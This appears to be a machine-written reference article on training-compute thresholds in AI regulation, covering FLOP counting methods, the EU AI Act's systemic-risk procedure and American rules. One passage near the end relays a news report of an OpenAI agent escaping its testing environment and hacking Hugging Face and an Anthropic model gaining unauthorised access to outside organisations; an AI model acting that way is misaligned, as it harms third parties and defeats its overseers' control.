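# Training-compute thresholds as triggers for AI safety review, and their effect on races between developers

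## What training compute is and why regulators measure it

A training-compute threshold is an amount of calculation, set by a law or a company policy, above which anyone training an artificial intelligence (AI) model must notify an authority, run safety tests or, in some proposals, stop. The European Union's AI Act puts its main threshold at 10^25 operations, and the American executive order that began the practice put its threshold at 10^26. Developers build the leading AI systems by running enormous numbers of simple calculations on specialised chips, and for more than a decade the systems that took more calculation have generally been more capable. Regulators who want to find the most capable models early have therefore started by counting calculations.

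### FLOP and FLOP/s

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single step, such as one multiplication, in the number format that computers use for very large and very small values. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

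*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100, an older-generation chip, runs at up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 such chips running at the same speed for a week.

The distinction between total compute and speed matters in law because some rules apply to speed. The 2023 US executive order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, whatever their owners used them for. A training-compute threshold applies only to the total, so a training run on a slow cluster will cross it if it lasts long enough.

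### Where the operations go

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. The largest part of training has traditionally been pre-training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, the model makes predictions about them, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge.

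Developers then refine the base model in a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or an automatic checker score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a checker can test whether the answer is right.

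Inference is the use of the finished model to compute replies to users' questions. One reply takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular product answers so many questions that its inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Using more compute on each question can also let a system solve harder problems. "Reasoning" systems do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

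Thresholds normally count training compute and exclude inference, but it is less settled how much post-training they should count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That advice looks weaker in 2026, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use. The EU's rules count every stage that raises a model's abilities before release.

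Even the broadest of these counts covers only part of the compute a company uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares spent on final runs were about 23% and 12% respectively.

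### How large the numbers are

Three levels come up again and again in regulation: 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The last is a thousand times the first.

Denain and Wu, who work with the research institute Epoch AI, also give a way to convert FLOP into a dollar cost. They divide the total FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented chip, peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. No training run keeps its chips at their peak, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of it for pre-training. The table combines these figures with a mid-October 2026 rental price from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table's last column draws on Epoch AI's estimates for named models and, for the lowest level, on the European Commission's *General FAQ* about the AI Act.

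| Training compute | Time on a single H100 at 35% of peak | Cost of renting the chips | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 9 years | $220,000 to $510,000 | Typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 920 years | $22 million to $51 million | Roughly half of GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 9,200 years | $220 million to $510 million | Between Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) and Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |

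These costs are rough, and they leave out salaries and all earlier experiments. Advertised rents in the same week were almost 30% above the transaction price, while a developer with newer chips may well pay less per operation. Still, the costs agree with two other estimates. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts a run of 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the development of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures are far lower, at $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, but they assumed a rent of $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic.

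Compute levels that only a few developers can reach soon come within reach of more. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 had 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December of that year the largest data centre could have done more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. Based on past trends, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

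The largest training run on public record is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The true record is probably higher, since leading developers often do not publish the figures outsiders would need to estimate their compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

### Why more compute has meant more ability

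The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's training compute to its loss. Loss measures the size of the errors a model makes when it predicts, for example, the next word of a text it has not seen before. Loss falls as compute rises, smoothly enough that researchers can forecast the improvement. The curve holds only if the developer enlarges the model and its dataset in the right proportion, so loss may not fall as predicted if good data is scarce. Scaling laws are also based on past models and may not hold for future ones.

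Regulators care whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software or walk a novice through making a pathogen, and these abilities follow compute less smoothly than loss does. The early, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the scores jumped well above chance, and they kept climbing with scale. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that this may explain the jumps but doubts that it makes them harmless, because all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter in practice. If a much larger model can have an ability that nobody thought to test for, its size alone is a reason to look at it more closely.

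Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link between training compute and performance on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that got half the questions right would get about 69% right with a tenfold increase. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models of their day to compute, but across the whole sample compute explains only 32% of the differences between models. The link is therefore strong among the very largest models, to which a high threshold applies, and much weaker among smaller ones.

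### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest argument for using this link in regulation. They say that a careful risk estimate or a thorough test of a model's abilities would measure danger better than compute does. But a regulator first has to decide which models deserve that attention, and this first sorting requires a measure that is easy to obtain and available early. Capability tests need a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release.

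Compute does well on both counts. It is a single number that a developer can calculate from the design of the model or from records of chip use. A developer can also know it in advance, because booking tens of thousands of chips requires a plan for using them. The AI Act relies on this advance knowledge. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that its model will cross it, which can happen before training ends. A regulator can then ask for precautions during the run, such as protection against theft of the weights.

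Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. A company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. A capability test usually requires much closer access to the model.

Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on some benchmark score could train the model to do badly on that benchmark and lose little else. But a developer who cuts compute without changing its method gets a weaker model, which is presumably also less dangerous. Better algorithms do let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, and think the threshold should be updated to reflect it.

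Their remaining argument is that a high threshold is fair to small developers, because compute costs money and the threshold exempts those least able to afford the paperwork. This is convincing at 10^25 FLOP, because reaching it costs about $22 million in chip time, which no university group would spend inadvertently. It is much weaker at 10^23, because a start-up can afford a few hundred thousand dollars, and Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed that level by May 2025. The Commission uses 10^23 only as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. A fixed threshold also exempts fewer developers over time, because compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

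Training compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each of these links is loose. The last depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger scrutiny, while what the developer must do should depend on evaluations of the model itself. They would allow a few precautions to begin automatically, provided the developer can drop them once tests show they were unnecessary.

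Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide when a fuller risk assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and makes a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The user count does not determine the result of that assessment.

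### Report, review, prohibition

Compute thresholds entered policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU had already adopted its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Providers can contest this presumption.

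A compute threshold can trigger very different requirements, though debates often treat them as the same. The mildest is a report, in which the developer tells an authority that a large model exists or is on its way, how it is secured, and what any tests have found. Executive Order 14110 relied mainly on such reports. A report leaves the developer free to carry on and is useful because of what the government learns from it.

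A review goes further, because someone has to examine the model and act on the results. The AI Act requires providers of models above its threshold to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks they find. A model that crosses the threshold may pass with little change or need a lot of work.

Under a prohibition, exceeding the compute threshold is enough to bar a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for an upper limit beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational consortium that works on AI safety. Permit schemes fall between a review and a ban, because the developer may not proceed until the regulator agrees. Under the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposed American law, developers of higher-compute models would have to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before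 training or deployment.

In practice, these uses differ in how much harm a mistake does. If the threshold catches a harmless model, a reporting duty wastes some paperwork and a review wastes some weeks of testing, whereas a ban deprives the world of the model. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duty attached to it should be. By that rule, compute is good enough for a report and probably for a review, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban on any particular model. A ban can also be used to gain time, however, and for that purpose the threshold only has to stop the largest runs and need not separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

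## How the compute of a training run is counted

Whatever a compute threshold triggers, the developer first has to work out whether a model exceeds it. Developers estimate the total number of operations rather than counting them one by one, using either the model's design and the amount of data or the number of chips and how long they ran. For an ordinary pre-training run, the two estimates are usually fairly close. Deciding which computations to count towards a model's total is harder, and can change that total by much more than measurement error does.

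### Counting from the architecture

A dense model uses all of its parameters on every piece of text it processes. For such a model the standard approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a word or part of a word, and it counts toward D each time the model trains on it. In one worked example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

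The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how to change the parameters. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on the layer's input. It needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

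Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. The developer splits much of the network into sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token, so N should count only the active parameters, meaning those that help process a single token. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this count, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also uses it.

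Counting all of a model's parameters, rather than only those used on each token, can greatly overstate its training compute. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them on each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Putting the total number of parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, far over the threshold.

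Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a small model can have a higher count than a larger one. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another of its examples has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model passes the 10^23 FLOP level that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

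### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format. Nvidia lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one, so using the wrong figure makes the compute estimate off by a factor of two. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, and it falls when chips wait for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

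The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore finish a training run in perhaps half the time and at half the cost, but the operation count stays the same.

The hardware method counts everything that ran on the chips, including unusual training techniques that have no simple formula. But it cannot separate operations by purpose, which is a problem when a law counts some activities and excludes others. It also doesn't work for another company's chips, so a developer who buys synthetic data from a rival's commercial model cannot tell how much compute was used to produce it.

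An estimate that relies on a guessed utilisation can be badly wrong. The European Commission estimates that one model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the architecture formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times the highest token count the Commission lists for any model. *UberWeb* gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size. Either the chips ran at far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included work other than training the small model.

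### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model is old by now, but Meta published enough about its training for outsiders to try both methods. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Glenn Lockwood's technical notes, *Llama 3.1*. The architecture formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

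This matches the training budget that Meta's researchers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The hardware method starts from Meta's own figure of 30.84 million H100-hours, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. That is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if every chip ran at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Meta's researchers report a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% in a stage that used very long texts. Applying these percentages lowers the estimate to between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 25% above the architecture figure.

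Part of the gap arises because the 6 in the architecture formula leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same text and takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation that includes attention and comes to 4.06 × 10^25. Nvidia's benchmarking figures for the same model also imply about 9% more operations per token than the simple formula gives.

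The rest of the gap probably comes from what the hours include. Meta's utilisation figures describe training while it runs normally, whereas the 30.84 million hours are a total for the whole model and presumably include time when chips sat idle, repeated lost work or ran later stages of training. Breakdowns alone explain little of the gap. A chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1%.

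Recomputation is another common reason for the hardware estimate to exceed the formula's. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed, which adds operations that the formula omits. Meta's researchers avoided this when they trained on texts of ordinary length. In any case, an average utilisation of 37% over all the hours, just below the lowest figure Meta reports, would lower the hardware estimate to 4.06 × 10^25 operations, leaving little of the difference to explain.

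The gap is larger for other models. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable variation. They proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one.

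The European Commission chose a looser rule, which lets providers (the companies that put a model on the EU market) use any method as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. Llama 3.1 405B is far above the 10^25 threshold on any estimate, so the permitted error doesn't affect its status. But if a provider estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. With a 30% error, a model whose estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold.

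### What the European Commission counts

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, with an annex on how to estimate training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them. The 10^23 criterion was still current a year later, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

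The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 criterion, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative training compute, a much broader measure. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the Commission explicitly settles some of the harder cases.

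Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model has generated for use in training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it threw away. If a provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider could not have found the best 10 without generating the rest.

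Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse. They compared such data to text written by people, which adds no FLOP to anyone's count, and doubted that an auditor could tell which model had produced it. But they acknowledged that the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute, part of its explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation as something to include. The Commission followed the recital for private data but exempted public data, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other data on the internet. Read literally, the exemption would let a developer reduce its count by publishing the data it generated.

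A developer can also build a model by merging the weights of existing models or by training further from existing weights. In both cases the Commission adds the compute that went into the earlier weights. Erben and colleagues worried that this would overstate what such a model can do, because merging usually brings diminishing returns. In their example, a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding up their compute gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that a developer could exploit this by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one. For ordinary merging, in which the models often share an ancestor, they would count the shared base once and add the compute used separately on each branch.

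The Commission's list of compute that providers may leave out is just as important:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which measure the model without improving it
- exploratory research whose only product is what the researchers learned, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data
- the training of a "parent" model, when the developer uses that model's outputs to teach a new one (a technique known as distillation)
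- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers
- recomputation to save memory.

The exemption for exploratory research excludes a great deal of compute, since final training runs account for only a minority of what AI companies spend on research compute. The exemption for parent models is harder to defend if the aim is to track ability. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then use that model to teach a small one with a tenth as much compute. The small model would stay under 10^25 FLOP, even though much of its ability came from the large one. Erben and colleagues defend the exemption on the practical ground that nobody knows how to convert a teacher's contribution into a number of operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators assume reusing a model in this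 way reduces the compute a developer needs by up to tenfold.

### Changes by the original developer and by others

The Commission counts everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model. A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 must therefore keep a running total, because later training could push the model past that threshold.

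A business that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version, with legal duties of its own, only if it changes the model significantly. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or very roughly $28 million to $65 million in chip rental at the prices in the previous section's table. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

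It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on another billion tokens takes a hundred times as much compute for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with a billion. A fixed limit would have made it much easier to become a provider by modifying a large model.

If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk category and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. This can be much stricter. If Meta had kept Llama's figures secret, a modifier who couldn't estimate them would have faced a limit about four times lower.

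Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower fraction than the EU's one-third, though for a slightly different purpose. They want American regulators to add fine-tuning compute to a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% over pre-training performance once it reached 14.4%. By that standard, a company could change a model measurably while staying far below the EU's threshold.

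### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, nearly all the arithmetic goes into adjusting the weights on existing data. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own data by attempting problems, and the developer may then train on only some of those attempts.

Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, which take about 2 operations per parameter per token, while training on it takes the usual 6. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the total. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, it uses 20 operations per parameter on generation for every 6 on training, so a count limited to weight updates would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute. If it keeps one in a hundred, the count would leave out 97%.

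In game-playing systems, generating the training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and it searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a move and only 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the weight updates would therefore capture less than 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play in the count, because the games depend on the model's state when they are played and would be much less useful for training a different model.

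The share of compute that goes to post-training has varied widely among language models. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, added about 1% to its pre-training compute. When the Allen Institute for AI tuned the same model to favour answers that a judge had rated as more useful, that step took around 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the original run. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from China, used about 20% of its compute for post-training. Developers have come to rely much more on post-training since that model appeared in early 2025, so leaving it out of the count, which once made little difference, can now decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

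The Commission's annex has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, but its rules make it fairly clear what counts toward the 10^25 threshold. A model's private attempts are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts, even for attempts the developer discards. Training the reward model does not count, but running it to score the attempts probably does, since scoring contributes to the model's capabilities and is not on the list of exemptions. It is less clear what counts toward the 10^23 criterion, because it is debatable whether generating an attempt contributes "directly" to a parameter update.

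The table below applies three counting rules to a hypothetical project, with all amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP. The developer trains on one in ten of its reinforcement-learning attempts. One column covers pre-training alone, which is the count Heim and Koessler recommended to regulators in 2024. The column for weight updates uses a strict reading of the narrower EU definition, and the last column follows the Commission's cumulative count.

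| Activity | Compute used | Pre-training only | Weight updates only | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the weights | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing the attempts | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Private synthetic data for pre-training | 1.5 | – | – | 1.5 |
| Evaluations | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| Exploratory experiments | 10.0 | – | – | – |
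| **Total** | **21.4** | **7.0** | **7.6** | **11.1** |

Only the cumulative count puts this model over 10^25. The developer used the same chips for the same number of hours in every column.

Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, which typically uses a much smaller share of the chips' peak speed than pre-training does. A developer who applied its pre-training utilisation to the hours spent generating attempts would overstate the count, so it has to measure utilisation separately for each.

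### The American definitions

American rules have given much less detail on how to count compute. Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the total. A developer could have stopped pre-training just below the threshold, fine-tuned heavily, and argued that it had nothing to report.

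California's legislature tried to close this gap in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, a fixed amount unlike the EU's one-third, at a cost of more than $10 million. An earlier draft also included models that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024, however little compute they used.

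SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations but drops the cost test. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law applies only to developers who have used that much compute themselves or intend to, so a small firm that modifies another developer's large model is not covered. The definition does not mention synthetic data or merged models, and it gives no formula or margin of error.

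These omissions can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If the project in the table were ten times larger, its pre-training would take 7 × 10^25 operations, and the developer could have argued that the executive order counted nothing else. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, which raises the total to 9.6 × 10^25 if the attempts are included, just short of California's threshold. Adding the compute used to generate the private synthetic data, as the European Commission does, would raise the total to 1.11 × 10^26 and put the model over that threshold.

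## What crossing a threshold triggers in law

The consequences of crossing a compute threshold depend heavily on where the developer does business. In the European Union, crossing it starts a procedure that can end with the European Commission taking the model off the market. The American laws enacted so far mostly require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Some American proposals would let an authority block a release, and one would let an authority suspend training.

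### One model through the EU procedure

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days and then sell access to it in the EU. If its chips work at a steady rate, the run will pass 10^23 FLOP after about seven hours and 10^25 after 30 days.

The European Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language. But it can exclude a model above this level that handles only a narrow range of tasks, or include a versatile model below it. Once a general-purpose model is on the EU market, the Commission expects its provider to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers who release a model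 free of charge under a truly open licence, with its weights public, may need only the copyright policy and the summary.

Much heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model above this level has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it classifies every model with such capabilities as a systemic risk. The European Commission must amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary, and people disagree about whether it should already have done so. Open models also lose their exemptions at this level, so an open developer who goes from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes on the ordinary paperwork and the systemic-risk duties at once.

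A company has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when it learns that its model will meet the threshold. The company in this example knows its total training compute when it settles the design and books the chips, so its notice could be due well before day 30, and quite possibly before day one. A company that planned to stay below the threshold but passed it through extra reinforcement learning would have two weeks from when it learned of this.

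The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the threshold. The company can start or continue training without waiting for a reply, because the notice is not an application for permission.

### Contesting the classification

Along with its notice, the company may argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" and based on the model's specific characteristics, and lets them succeed only "exceptionally". For example, a developer might argue that it spent its compute on a narrow scientific task and that the model is far behind the leading models at everything else.

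Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. A company that waited for the decision before starting its risk assessment could therefore be in breach.

The Commission can also classify a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its benchmark performance and its number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. This power matters most for models whose ability comes from something other than their own training compute, such as a small model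 that learned from a large one.

The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would include any model below the threshold that the Commission had designated.

### Duties above 10^25

A provider in the systemic-risk category has four further duties:

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
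- It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other attacks.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, provides much of the detail. A provider may follow the Code or show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

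Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put the model on the market. They also promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The second commitment could in principle stop a training run, but the company itself sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to proceed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

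These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it questions providers about how they assess and reduce risks. It held these dialogues throughout the first year and has said it will continue them. If they fail, it can use formal powers.

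*Article 91* lets the European Commission request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface and for the model's source code.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A provider can comply with a recall fairly easily if the model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back copies of weights it has published.

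Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that ignores these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The provider has a right to be heard before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

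The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recall in connection with actual incidents before.

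Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

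Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the duties belong to companies that place a model on the EU market. The Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, but only if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An agent that breaks out of a test before release does not clearly meet either condition. Training both models presumably took far more than 10^25 FLOP, so the dispute is about when the duties begin rather than the compute threshold.

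### Executive Order 14110

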